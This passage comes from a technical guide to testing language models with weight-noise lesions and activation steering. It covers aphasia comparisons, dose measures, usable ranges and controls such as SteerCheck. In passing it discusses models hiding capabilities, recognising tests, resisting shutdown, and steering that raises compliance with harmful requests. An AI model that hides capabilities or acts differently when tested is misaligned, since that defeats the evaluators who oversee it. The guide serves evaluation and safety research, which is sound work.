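Random noise on the weights can damage a component without removing it. The common form multiplies each selected weight w by a random factor:

w′ = w (1 + ε),

where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If w is 0.5, then ε = −0.4 turns it into 0.3, and ε = −1.4 turns it into −0.2. The evaluator controls the size of the lesion through σ and the share of weights affected, and its place through the choice of layer.

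The studies described below used large values of σ, from 1.1 to 2.0. About 18% of the affected weights change sign at 1.1, and about 31% do at 2.0. A mild lesion in these experiments therefore changes few weights but may change each of them a great deal.

Two lesions with the same settings can have different effects because the noise is random. Experimenters therefore repeat each setting with different seeds, the numbers used to start the random number generator. Recording a seed lets them recreate the lesion later, and reloading the original weights removes it. Evaluators have also used such noise to look for capabilities that a model hides.

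### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Two 2026 studies from a group at the University of South Carolina compared models damaged by noise with people who have aphasia, a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. Both used LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images, and the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which a person names 175 pictures. The researchers damaged one of the model's 40 language layers at a time, varying the share of units affected from 10% to 100% and using ten noise levels. A unit is one of the 5,120 positions in the layer's vectors, together with the weights attached to it. This gave 4,000 settings, each run with 50 random seeds.

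*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with 278 people to test whether it makes each type of error as often as patients do. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the model and 88 patients make each type of error on the same pictures. The two results can differ, because a model could make each type of error as often as patients do but on different pictures.

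| Response to a picture of a butterfly | Frequency comparable to patients' | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.50 |
| Related in meaning ("moth") | Yes | 0.32 |
| Related in meaning and sound ("dragonfly") | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word ("table") | Yes | 0.44 |
| No answer | Yes | 0.42 |
| Invented word that resembles the right one | Yes, counted with the next type | 0.35 |
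| Invented word that does not | Yes, counted with the previous type | 0.08, not significant |
| Real word that only sounds similar ("buttercup") | No, too rare | 0.11, not significant |

In both comparisons, the model did not match the patients on errors that replace the right word with a real word that only sounds like it. These errors made up at most 8.4% of the model's responses at the most susceptible layer, but about 38% of responses from the patients who made mainly this error. The second study had predicted this mismatch, because the model assembles words from pieces of spelling and has no separate stage for their sounds, so it has no easy way to pick a real word that sounds like the right one.

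The first study also looked for a setting to match each patient. For 97.8% of patients, some setting and seed reproduced the frequency of at least six of the seven response types, within the variation that patients show when they retake the test. That figure uses the best of 200,000 attempts per patient. Using the median over seeds at each patient's best setting lowered the share to 55.8%. A stricter comparison tried only five randomly chosen settings per patient and matched 34.9% of patients. When the experimenters drew the frequency of each response type separately, which destroyed the links between types, 25.8% of patients were still matched. The damaged model does reproduce some of the structure in patients' errors, but much of the 97.8% match rate comes from the size of the search.

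In the second study, the undamaged model's correct answers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the patients', so most of the agreement on which pictures are hard came from the noise. The model and the patients agreed less on the kinds of error. Leaving aside failures to answer, their most frequent error types did not match on any picture. The agreement by error type may also depend on the software. When Yang and colleagues ran the same model through a second program, built for comparing several models, only one or two response types matched instead of six.

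In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) found much less resemblance in longer texts. They took five text models of about a billion parameters each and set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component to zero. Another model scored the output, and 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia, for symptoms of the condition. The damaged models got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of their texts, compared with 10.9% of the human texts. Difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' texts and 22.2% of the human ones. Replacing weights with their averages gave similar results, so the use of zeros does not explain the difference. However, the naming studies used different models and a different task, and one-word answers leave little room for repetition.

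The South Carolina group argues that adding noise makes a better lesion than zeroing because noise can weaken a unit by degrees, while zeroing activations tends to make a model fail altogether. In an early comparison with 81 patients, noise matched at least six of the seven response types for 80.7% of patients, while two versions of zeroing did so for 56.2% and 54.2%. Noise had an advantage in this test because its strength can vary, which gives the search more settings to try. The two versions of zeroing should also have been equivalent, since Yang and colleagues describe both as silencing the chosen units completely. Yet one matched all seven types for 26.5% of patients and the other for 6.7%, a gap twice as large as the 10 points between noise and the better version of zeroing. The argument that noise is a finely adjustable lesion is sound, but this comparison does not establish that noise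 imitates aphasia better than zeroing does.

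## How dose is measured and how behaviour responds

A steering coefficient c that has no visible effect in one model can badly degrade the text of another. Evaluators therefore also measure dose by the length of the added vector relative to that of the model's own activations, and by how much the perturbation changes the model's predictions.

### Three measures of dose

Although the coefficient is the easiest measure of dose to report, it is the hardest to interpret. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes steering two models away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In Gemma, the main group of vectors outperformed random ones starting at a coefficient of 1,000 and worked best at 2,000. Qwen responded at 200, and some of its settings degraded at 500. Gemma's activation vectors may be longer, so these figures do not show that it is harder to steer.

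The length ratio corrects for this. It divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer:

ρ = |c v| / mean |h|.

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) report an average length of 103.7 for their Qwen model and 26.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. An added vector of length 20 is therefore 0.19 times the average length in Qwen and 0.75 times the average length in Llama.

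Doses with the same ratio of coefficient to activation length can still have different effects. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the dose that produced half of the full effect in six experiments on five models. The raw coefficients for these doses differed by a factor of 479. Dividing them by the length of each model's activations reduced the factor to about 22. The effect of a given ratio can also differ between layers of one model. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its coefficients by the activation length at each layer, which was about 75 at layer 22 of a small model and 188 at layer 24. The same scaled coefficients that worked at layer 22 made the text collapse at layer 24.

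Off-target KL measures the effect on the model's predictions directly. If p is a token's probability before steering and q its probability afterwards, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL = Σ p log(p / q),

summed over all tokens. It is zero when nothing changes. If two tokens start at 50% each and steering moves them to 60% and 40%, the KL is 0.02. If it moves them to 90% and 10%, the KL is 0.51. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, average this quantity over prompts unrelated to the behaviour under study. For small c, the result is about

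½ c² vᵀFv,

where F is the local Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to a small push in each direction.

Suppose vᵀFv is 1 for the direction (1, 0) and 0.01 for (0, 1). A push of length 0.4 gives a KL of 0.08 along (1, 0) but only 0.0008 along (0, 1). Reaching 0.08 along (0, 1) would take a push ten times as long.

Real models are far more uneven than this. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculated F for inner layers by starting from the sensitivity of the output probabilities and working back through the layers in between. In the smallest GPT-2, the most sensitive direction was about 10 million times as sensitive as the least. By the formula, a perturbation in the least sensitive direction would have to be about 3,000 times as long to give the same KL, although the formula no longer holds at such lengths.

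The differences between vectors that evaluators actually use are smaller, but still matter. Gupta and Gupta compared their steering vector with random vectors of the same length in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Length added | Length ratio | KL, steering vector | KL predicted from the first row | KL, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.019 | – | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.065 |
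| 30 | 0.29 | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.181 |

The steering vector's KL grows almost exactly with the square of the dose, as the formula predicts. At every length it is 1.7 to 1.9 times the KL of the random vectors. A random vector would need a length of about 27 to disturb the predictions as much as the steering vector does at 20, so some experimenters match their controls by KL instead of length.

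KL values from different studies are not directly comparable. Gupta and Gupta measured KL at the position where they steered, whereas Luo and colleagues averaged it over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. A study should therefore describe its prompts and the number of tokens over which it measured KL. It should also give c and the length of v so that others can repeat the run.

### What theory predicts

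Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how a very simple language model responds as the dose grows. In their model, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every text contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a text about its own concept than after any other text. The model has no attention or feed-forward layers. It stores one vector for each text, converts that vector into token scores with a single matrix, and has perfectly learned the probabilities in its training data. The steering vector is a difference of means.

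Under these assumptions, steering changes each token's score in proportion to a number M. This is the token's average log probability after texts with the target concept, minus its average log probability after the contrasting texts. A token that had probability p before steering has a probability afterwards proportional to

p e<sup>cM</sup>.

Suppose the target is joy and the model can choose among three words. "Ecstatic" has an M of 2, "happy" an M of 1 and "table" an M of 0.

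| c | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" | Joyful words together | Actual KL | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 4% | 94% | 6% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 15% | 44% | 56% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 78% | 11% | 11% | 89% | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 98% | 2.86 | 1.85 |

As the dose increases, "happy" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "ecstatic" displaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, but those of tokens with the highest M only rise and those of tokens with the lowest M only fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower doses than tokens inside it, so over a range of doses the concept is common but the model still uses a variety of words.

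The joyful words together follow an S-shaped curve, with small changes at both ends and large ones in the middle. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this shape for the target concept in general.

They also derive the cost. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text, and for small doses it rises by

½ c² × (variance of M),

averaged over texts. No part of the increase is proportional to c itself, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, and near the bottom of a curve a small step in either direction costs very little. In this simple model the increase equals the KL in the table, where the variance of M is 0.41. The formula gives 0.21 at both −1 and 1, which is too high on one side and too low on the other. As *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out, the approximation is local and does not bound the true KL from above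 or below.

Small doses cause little off-target disturbance relative to their effect on behaviour. Luo and colleagues' formulas imply that, when the dose c is small, the effect is proportional to c, while off-target KL is proportional to c². Halving a small dose therefore halves the effect but cuts the off-target KL to a quarter.

At very large doses, a real transformer behaves differently from the simple model because it rescales its activations. Once c v is much longer than the rest of the activation, only the direction of v matters, so the predictions no longer depend on the prompt and the loss levels off.

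Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and coding. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, and at a coefficient of 200 the most likely words fit the concept, such as "sadness" and "despair" for depression. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near a coefficient of zero and levelled off at large doses in every model. The minimum near zero is weak support for the theory's special assumptions, since any well-trained model should be near its lowest loss when unperturbed.

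The concept's presence followed an S-shaped curve less consistently. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each of twelve prompts, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but in some settings punctuation became the most likely token and the concept disappeared from the text.

### The shapes of measured curves

When Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20, the scores for most behaviours rose to a peak and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest coefficients. In the theory, the target concept never becomes less likely as the dose grows. The later fall in behaviour scores therefore probably reflects the breakdown of the text, since a judge can't find a personality trait in an answer that repeats one word.

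Different behaviours peaked at different doses. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours declined at lower coefficients than types of person such as pirates, while a few formatting habits kept strengthening at high coefficients. The best dose also depended on the number of example texts used to make the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, whereas vectors from more examples kept improving at higher ones and needed a higher coefficient to break the text. A dose that suits one version of a vector may therefore be too low or too high for another.

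Some curves have more abrupt changes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns among five traits of an AI agent:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose until the output suddenly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, medium doses made performance worse, and higher ones led to a new, stable behaviour with very different output.
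- For persistence and attitude to risk, higher doses only suppressed the agent's usual habit of asking the user, without putting any other action in its place.

An evaluator who tested eagerness to use tools only at a medium dose would have concluded that the vector did nothing but damage the model. The paper concludes that collapse depends on a vector's direction as well as its size. Its example is less convincing than this general point, because the deference vector, which broke the model at a multiplier of 3, was 2.7 times as long as the autonomy vector, which did not break it at that multiplier.

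Incoherent text can also make the response appear to reverse. In one of Pinto's experiments, on the open model OLMo-2-7B, the measured response was 0.995 at a dose of 30 and −0.005 at 43, but only 23% of the answers were coherent at 30 and only 1% at 43. Pinto's software fitted a downward-sloping S-shaped curve to these points and placed the half-effect dose at 37, where coherence had already collapsed. That estimate made the model seem to need a much higher dose as an agent than in chat, whereas the points where the measured responses crossed the halfway level suggested a slightly lower one. Pinto excluded the experiment from the main conclusions.

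### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, usually stated as the dose that gives half of its maximum effect (EC50), from its efficacy, the size of that maximum. Pinto applied this distinction to models steered first in ordinary chat and then as agents with tools. The steering vectors induced or bypassed a behaviour, such as refusing requests. In the six usable experiments, the fitted maximum effect was nearly the same in both settings, but the EC50 often changed. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 17.0 in chat to 6.2 in the agent setting, and in Gemma-3-12B it fell by 38%. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9, though the increase was not statistically clear under a stricter rule for excluding high doses.

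These shifts make comparisons at a single dose unreliable. In another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent setting was ten times the effect in chat at one dose, but 0.84 times the effect in chat at another. At a low dose, only one of the two dose-response curves has begun to rise. At a high dose, both are nearly flat, so their ratio is close to 1. A safety evaluator who chooses a dose in chat and then uses it on an agent may get a much stronger or weaker effect than intended.

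Pinto fitted a curve only if it had at least five doses, the highest dose was at least four times the lowest, and the half-effect dose fell between them. Only one of 25 pairs of curves from an earlier study of the same question met this standard.

### The usable range

The usable range runs from the lowest dose with a reliable effect to the highest dose before the first unacceptable side effect. This range can be empty. Its upper end depends on which side effects the evaluator measures and how much damage the evaluator accepts.

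Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this trade-off for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and resistance to shutdown, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering worked best, then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2. In each direction, Raj picked the coefficient with the largest effect that kept lost capability within a limit. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science and common sense. Raj then fixed the dose and repeated the measurements on new questions.

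| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable dose, of 56 | Effect and capability both confirmed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects were stable, with an average gain of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Most failures came from the capability tests. Under the 1-point limit, these failures may partly reflect statistical uncertainty, because Raj required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. For example, a harmless dose might change 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, with equal numbers getting better and worse. The interval would then extend about 1.1 points on either side of zero, so the dose would fail.

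Raj also compared each chosen vector with 20 controls of each of three kinds: random vectors of equal length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors matched by off-target KL. The chosen vectors beat nearly all of the equal-length controls in 96% of cases, the shuffled-label controls in 72% and the KL-matched controls in 84%. The controls had average effects close to zero, so the chosen vectors' effects did not come from disruption alone.

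Doses chosen under the 3-point limit on three tests still lowered accuracy on school mathematics by an average of 10.2 points. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also rose by 6.6%.

Effects on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to written answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 under steering in either direction. In 12 of 288 sets of written answers, at least one answer never ended. All 12 sets were from Llama 3.1.

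Gupta and Gupta's experiment shows how an evaluator can find the upper end of the range. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B passages that contradicted facts it had learned, and steered it towards following the passage. Without steering, it followed the passage on 64 of 137 questions. It did so on 78 at a steering strength of 20, on 80 at 30 and on 77 at 40. The count at 30 is only two or three higher than at 20 and 40, so the effect may have levelled off after 20.

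The side effects kept growing. At 20, the KL was 0.076, below the limit of 0.1 that Gupta and Gupta took from an earlier study of refusal. Two capability tests showed no significant loss, and the model's recall of facts without a passage was unchanged. At 30, the KL was 0.170 and recall fell from 31.6% to 29.8%. Going from 20 to 30 gained two questions and more than doubled the change in the model's predictions, as measured by KL.

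Whether 20 passes depends on how strict the criterion is. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, which Gupta and Gupta count as a pass because the difference is about one standard error. That puts the lower end of the confidence interval at around −6 points, so the same result would fail even Raj's 5-point limit. Finding no significant loss is much weaker evidence than showing that any loss is small, especially when the test has few questions.

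*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods and finds that the intended effect and the side effects generally grew together as the strength increased, which suggests that this trade-off is common. An evaluator can choose the strength, but should not expect a strong effect without side effects.

### A worked dose series

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a sycophancy vector changes the written answers of an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The numbers below are reasonable starting points for the evaluator to adjust after a small pilot.

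1. **Set the scale.** Measure the average activation length at the chosen layer. In the pilot, double the length ratio from 0.025 until the text begins to break down, in order to find roughly where the main series should end.

2. **Choose the doses.** If the text begins to break down at a ratio between 0.2 and 0.4, use 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.28. Each dose is about 1.4 times the one before, so the KL roughly doubles at each step. Run all six with both signs, plus an unsteered baseline, which makes 13 conditions. The effects of the two signs need not be equally strong. Add matched controls at the same doses.

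3. **Repeat the runs.** Use the same 200 prompts in every condition and sample five answers to each, for 13,000 answers in total. Start every run from the same saved state. Five answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts, so calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. If the budget is tight, reduce the number of answers per prompt before the number of prompts.

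4. **Score a fixed set.** Decide before steering which prompts count, and report unreadable or undecided answers separately instead of dropping them. When Gupta and Gupta left out undecided answers, one estimated effect shrank from −16.2 to −4.0 percentage points and a false bump appeared in the dose curve.

5. **Check for damage at every dose.** Have a judge who does not know the dose rate coherence, and count answers that repeat themselves or never end. Measure off-target KL on unrelated prompts. Test capability with about 1,500 multiple-choice questions and several hundred mathematics problems that require written solutions. For a safety evaluation, also check whether the model's refusals and truthfulness have changed.

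6. **Fix the limits in advance.** For example, allow at most 2 percentage points more incoherent answers than at baseline, a KL of at most 0.1, and a capability loss whose 95% confidence interval stays within 3 points.

7. **Stop by rule.** Begin with the smallest dose and work upwards, separately for each sign. The first dose that fails a check ends the usable range. Run one more dose to see whether the behaviour levels off, reverses or collapses, then stop. If every dose passes and the effect is still growing, continue with the same spacing. If no dose below the limit has a reliable effect, report that the usable range is empty.

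8. **Confirm the result.** Choose one dose from the usable range and test it on new prompts and new capability questions without further adjustment. If it fails, report the failure, because trying other doses on the same questions would turn the confirmation into another round of selection.

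## Controls that show which change caused the effect

A vector labeled "honesty" can make a model's answers more honest for several reasons. It may represent honesty. It may disrupt the model, for example by making it worse at inventing a plausible lie. Or it may represent some other difference between the texts used to compute it, such as their length or the letter of the right answer. The response curve can look the same in all three cases, so evaluators repeat the experiment with controls that each rule out a particular explanation.

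### Sham runs and random directions

A sham run follows the whole procedure with the dose set to zero. If its results differ from the ordinary baseline, the cause is the software, the hardware or chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) includes a sham run in its study of requests that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes answers and sometimes asks the user to clarify. The original answers came from a commercial hosting service, but steering required a local copy of the model. In the sham run, the local copy asked for clarification on 40% of 50 requests, close to the hosted model's 42% on the full set of 100. Steering moved the rate from 0% at the strongest negative dose to 86% at the strongest positive one, far more than the change of software could explain.

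To test whether the vector's direction matters, evaluators compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. Random vectors can have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the experimenters steered the open model OLMo towards or away from a category labelled SOCIAL in its stories. A random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points. At the same dose, positive steering scored 23.7 points above the random direction, and negative steering 17.8 points below it. Compared with the unsteered model, the effects were +17.1 and −24.4 points, so which sign seems to work better depends on the comparison used.

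A random direction of equal length is a weaker control when experimenters remove a direction than when they add one. Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction for clarifying questions, which cut the number of these questions from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 in another. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of most answers. But an activation with 8,192 numbers typically has only about 1/90 of its length along a random direction, so this ablation removed very little. A stricter control would remove as much of the activation as ablating the clarifying-question direction did.

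Vectors of equal length can still disrupt the model to different degrees, as Gupta and Gupta's measurements showed. A better control scales each random vector until its off-target KL matches that of the tested vector. If a small push c v changes a behaviour score s by c vᵀ∇s and causes a KL of κ = ½ c² vᵀFv, then

change in s ≈ √(2κ) × vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv).

Here ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and F is again the sensitivity of the predictions. With κ fixed, a vector can have a larger effect only if it points closer to the direction that raises the score most for a given amount of disruption.

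### Reversed vectors and shuffled labels

Testing the reversed vector, −v, distinguishes an effect that depends on the vector's direction from general damage. Damage often moves the score the same way whether v is added or subtracted, whereas a vector that represents honesty should make answers less honest when reversed. However, reversing v also reverses anything else it represents. If the honest texts used to build v were shorter than the dishonest ones, −v may make answers both longer and less honest.

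Shuffled labels test whether any vector from the same texts would have worked. For each contrast pair, the evaluator randomly chooses which text counts as positive, then computes the difference of means as before, using the same texts and layer. This control cannot detect an unwanted difference that is present in all the pairs, because shuffling removes that difference along with the intended one. For example, if the honest texts are consistently longer than the dishonest ones, an honesty vector that works through length could still outperform every shuffled vector.

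### The SteerCheck audit

Luo and colleagues combined several of these controls in SteerCheck, published in August 2026, and fixed the pass marks before seeing the results. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy at layer 28 and measured how far its preference between two given answers shifted on 128 test items. The average shift was 4.23 on the scale of the model's token scores.

The intervention was compared with 960 others, 320 from each of three families. The first family used random directions, and the second used random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations varied most. The third, the sign-randomised family, used vectors made from the original contrast pairs with shuffled labels. All the vectors had an off-target KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11.

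| Comparison family | 95% of effects were below | Effects above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the tested vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Passing required a p-value below 0.01. The tested vector passed against both random families but narrowly failed against the sign-randomised one, where the p-value was 0.016. That would pass at the customary limit of 0.05.

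Luo and colleagues also required the vector to do well on the items where it worked worst. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, a shift in the wrong direction, and the vector failed this second test against all three families. The failure is weak evidence against the vector because they had not measured how large an effect the test could detect.

Some vectors can pass the audit. A vector for continuing English text in French passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector for less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, none of these three passes held under a small departure from the test's assumptions.

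### Why shuffled vectors resemble the original

Suppose four contrast pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, the tested vector, is (2, 0). If the coin tosses reverse only the first pair, the average becomes (1, −0.5). This shuffled vector is much shorter but points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to (2, 0). Scaling it up to the same KL then restores the lost strength.

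Over many shuffles, the cosines average zero, because as many vectors point against the original as along it. Their standard deviation is roughly

A = (typical extent of a pair's difference along the tested vector) / (typical length of a pair's difference),

where "typical" means the root mean square. More pairs don't help, because they shorten the whole shuffled vector and its part along the original by the same factor. In the SteerCheck experiment, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. The four shuffled vectors with larger effects than the original had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues found a similar overlap in 21 combinations of data, model and layer, all from the Qwen family. Raj's vectors outperformed their shuffled controls on average but less reliably than their random ones, and this overlap may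 be the reason.

The overlap does not invalidate the p-value. The test is valid if, apart from the intended concept, either text of a pair could equally well have been the positive one. That is hard to check here because every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". But the overlap limits what a failure can show. Some of the shuffled vectors were close to copies of the tested one, so the failure shows that the test could not distinguish the vector from others that point in nearly the same direction, not that the original labels were irrelevant.

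Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with any such test. They also plotted effect against cosine for all 960 interventions. Random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the tested vector's. Directions with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.7 had 91%. The reversed vector had an effect of −3.90, so direction matters, but a wide range of directions produces most of the effect. These results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

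Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector, because adding any component that barely affects the output gives a different vector with almost the same effect. The mathematical argument is sound for small perturbations, but the experiments support it less well. Two sentiment vectors for Llama with a cosine similarity of −0.54 gave similar scores, which would also happen if neither vector had much effect.

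Luo and colleagues also tested whether their vectors made models more accurate or merely more contrary. They presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of the combinations, it also lowered the score by more than the permitted 0.10 when the user was right. In those cases, steering seems to have made the model more likely to oppose the user regardless of the facts. The results for written answers were different. Three human raters found that steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without significantly lowering it when the user was right. Qwen showed no clear improvement.

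### When the vector carries the answer format

Even when random controls seem to confirm an effect, most of it can come from an unwanted difference between the contrast texts. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting by answering A, B or C. They built vectors using one assignment of letters to these judgements, then tested the same vectors with the letters reassigned. A vector that carried the meaning "expected" should favour whichever letter now stood for it.

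With the original letters, steering shifted the scores by 4.63 more than random vectors of equal length did. Under the five other letter assignments, the shift towards the old letters was 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A part of each vector that made up 15.4% of its squared length on average produced 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing that part did not make the vectors follow the intended meaning.

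The problem did not occur on a different set of moral judgements, where the vectors followed the meaning under every assignment of the letters. An evaluator can check for it by reassigning the letters and by testing open-ended answers. Gao and colleagues found that a published refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice scores but did not increase refusal in written answers.

A placebo task is another way to look for such side effects. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) built a generosity vector from a game in which a player decides how much money to give away, then applied it while the model answered numerical puzzles with no social content. If the vector raised those answers too, it might represent larger numbers rather than generosity.

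### Vectors for rival concepts

A vector may also represent something broader than its label. In October 2026, Xu and Sun introduced a control for this, the competing-target test, in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built two vectors and used each as the control for the other. One was for Kantian deontology, in which an act's morality depends on whether it follows a moral rule, and the other was for act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare the act brings about.

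To make a vector, they subtracted a model's activations under a neutral instruction from its activations under an instruction to apply the framework. They steered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight moral dilemmas that had played no part in building the vectors. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. The specificity of the Kantian vector is

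(Kantian score with the Kantian vector) − (Kantian score with the utilitarian vector).

Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.20 to 0.50, and the utilitarian vector raises it to 0.48. The Kantian vector looks effective compared with no steering, but its specificity (the difference between the scores under the two vectors) is only 0.02.

Xu and Sun averaged this figure with its utilitarian counterpart and decided in advance that a value below 1/12 (about 0.08) would be too small to be useful. They tested three ways of computing the vectors, each at two positive doses. In all three models, every combination fell below this threshold, with upper confidence bounds of at most 0.05. Written instructions, by contrast, separated the frameworks by 0.74 to 0.98. Depending on the model and dose, 5% to 59% of the paired answers were identical word for word.

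These doses were low, so the vectors may have seemed interchangeable only because neither had much effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, most of the identical answers also matched the unsteered answer. The later experiments largely answer this objection. Even with vectors up to twice as long as the average shift caused by the written instruction, the framework pairs produced at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting did. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, passed the test in all three models at the highest of these doses.

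The geometry of the vectors suggests why. Any two vectors consist of a shared part s and a difference d:

v<sub>Kant</sub> = s + d and v<sub>utilitarian</sub> = s − d.

If the vectors for two ethical frameworks are (4, 1) and (4, −1), their average, s, is (4, 0), and half their difference, d, is (0, 1). Only d distinguishes the frameworks, and it accounts for 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the three models, d accounted for 5% to 8%. The shared part, s, pointed in roughly the same direction as the effect of an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one. A random control cannot reveal this because it does not contain the shared part.

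Using d alone helped somewhat. At larger doses, it recovered between 25% and 40% of the separation achieved by prompting before answer quality fell too far. The scores are uncertain because a second judging model agreed only weakly with the first on the Kantian ratings, although its ratings led to the same verdicts.

A control vector provides a more demanding test when the concept it represents could also explain the effect. For a deception vector, a control vector for role-play or evasiveness would be more informative than one for cheerfulness.

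### Effects of unrelated vectors on safety

In March 2026, Li, Fastowski and colleagues reported in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that using vectors to steer six models towards traits with no explicit connection to refusal changed how they handled harmful requests. Some vectors raised the rate of compliance with these requests by as much as 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Vectors that made a model refuse more harmful requests could also make it refuse more harmless ones.

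The cosine between the trait vector and the model's refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests in its activations, was a better guide to the vector's effect on safety. In one test, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in each of the five larger models, but it predicted nothing in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part from the vectors reduced their average effect on safety by only about 15% to 25% in the larger models. The overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but most of the effect must have other causes.

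Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used optimisation to search for the part responsible for harmful compliance instead of assuming it was the refusal direction. Removing that part brought average harmful compliance close to or below the unsteered level in three models and largely kept the intended effect.

Ordinary checks for side effects can miss this damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that steering mostly preserved general abilities and behaviour closely related to the target, but consistently failed to preserve that related behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input.

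These controls matter for tests of hidden behaviour. Suppose an evaluator uses a steering vector to suppress a model's signs of recognising a test, and the model then complies with more harmful requests. The model may have refused those requests before only because it recognised the test, or the vector may have weakened its refusals directly. The evaluator can help separate these explanations by testing vectors for unrelated topics at the same off-target KL divergence, and by repeating the experiment with the refusal-related part of the original vector removed.

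### Which claim each control supports

| Claim | Control | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
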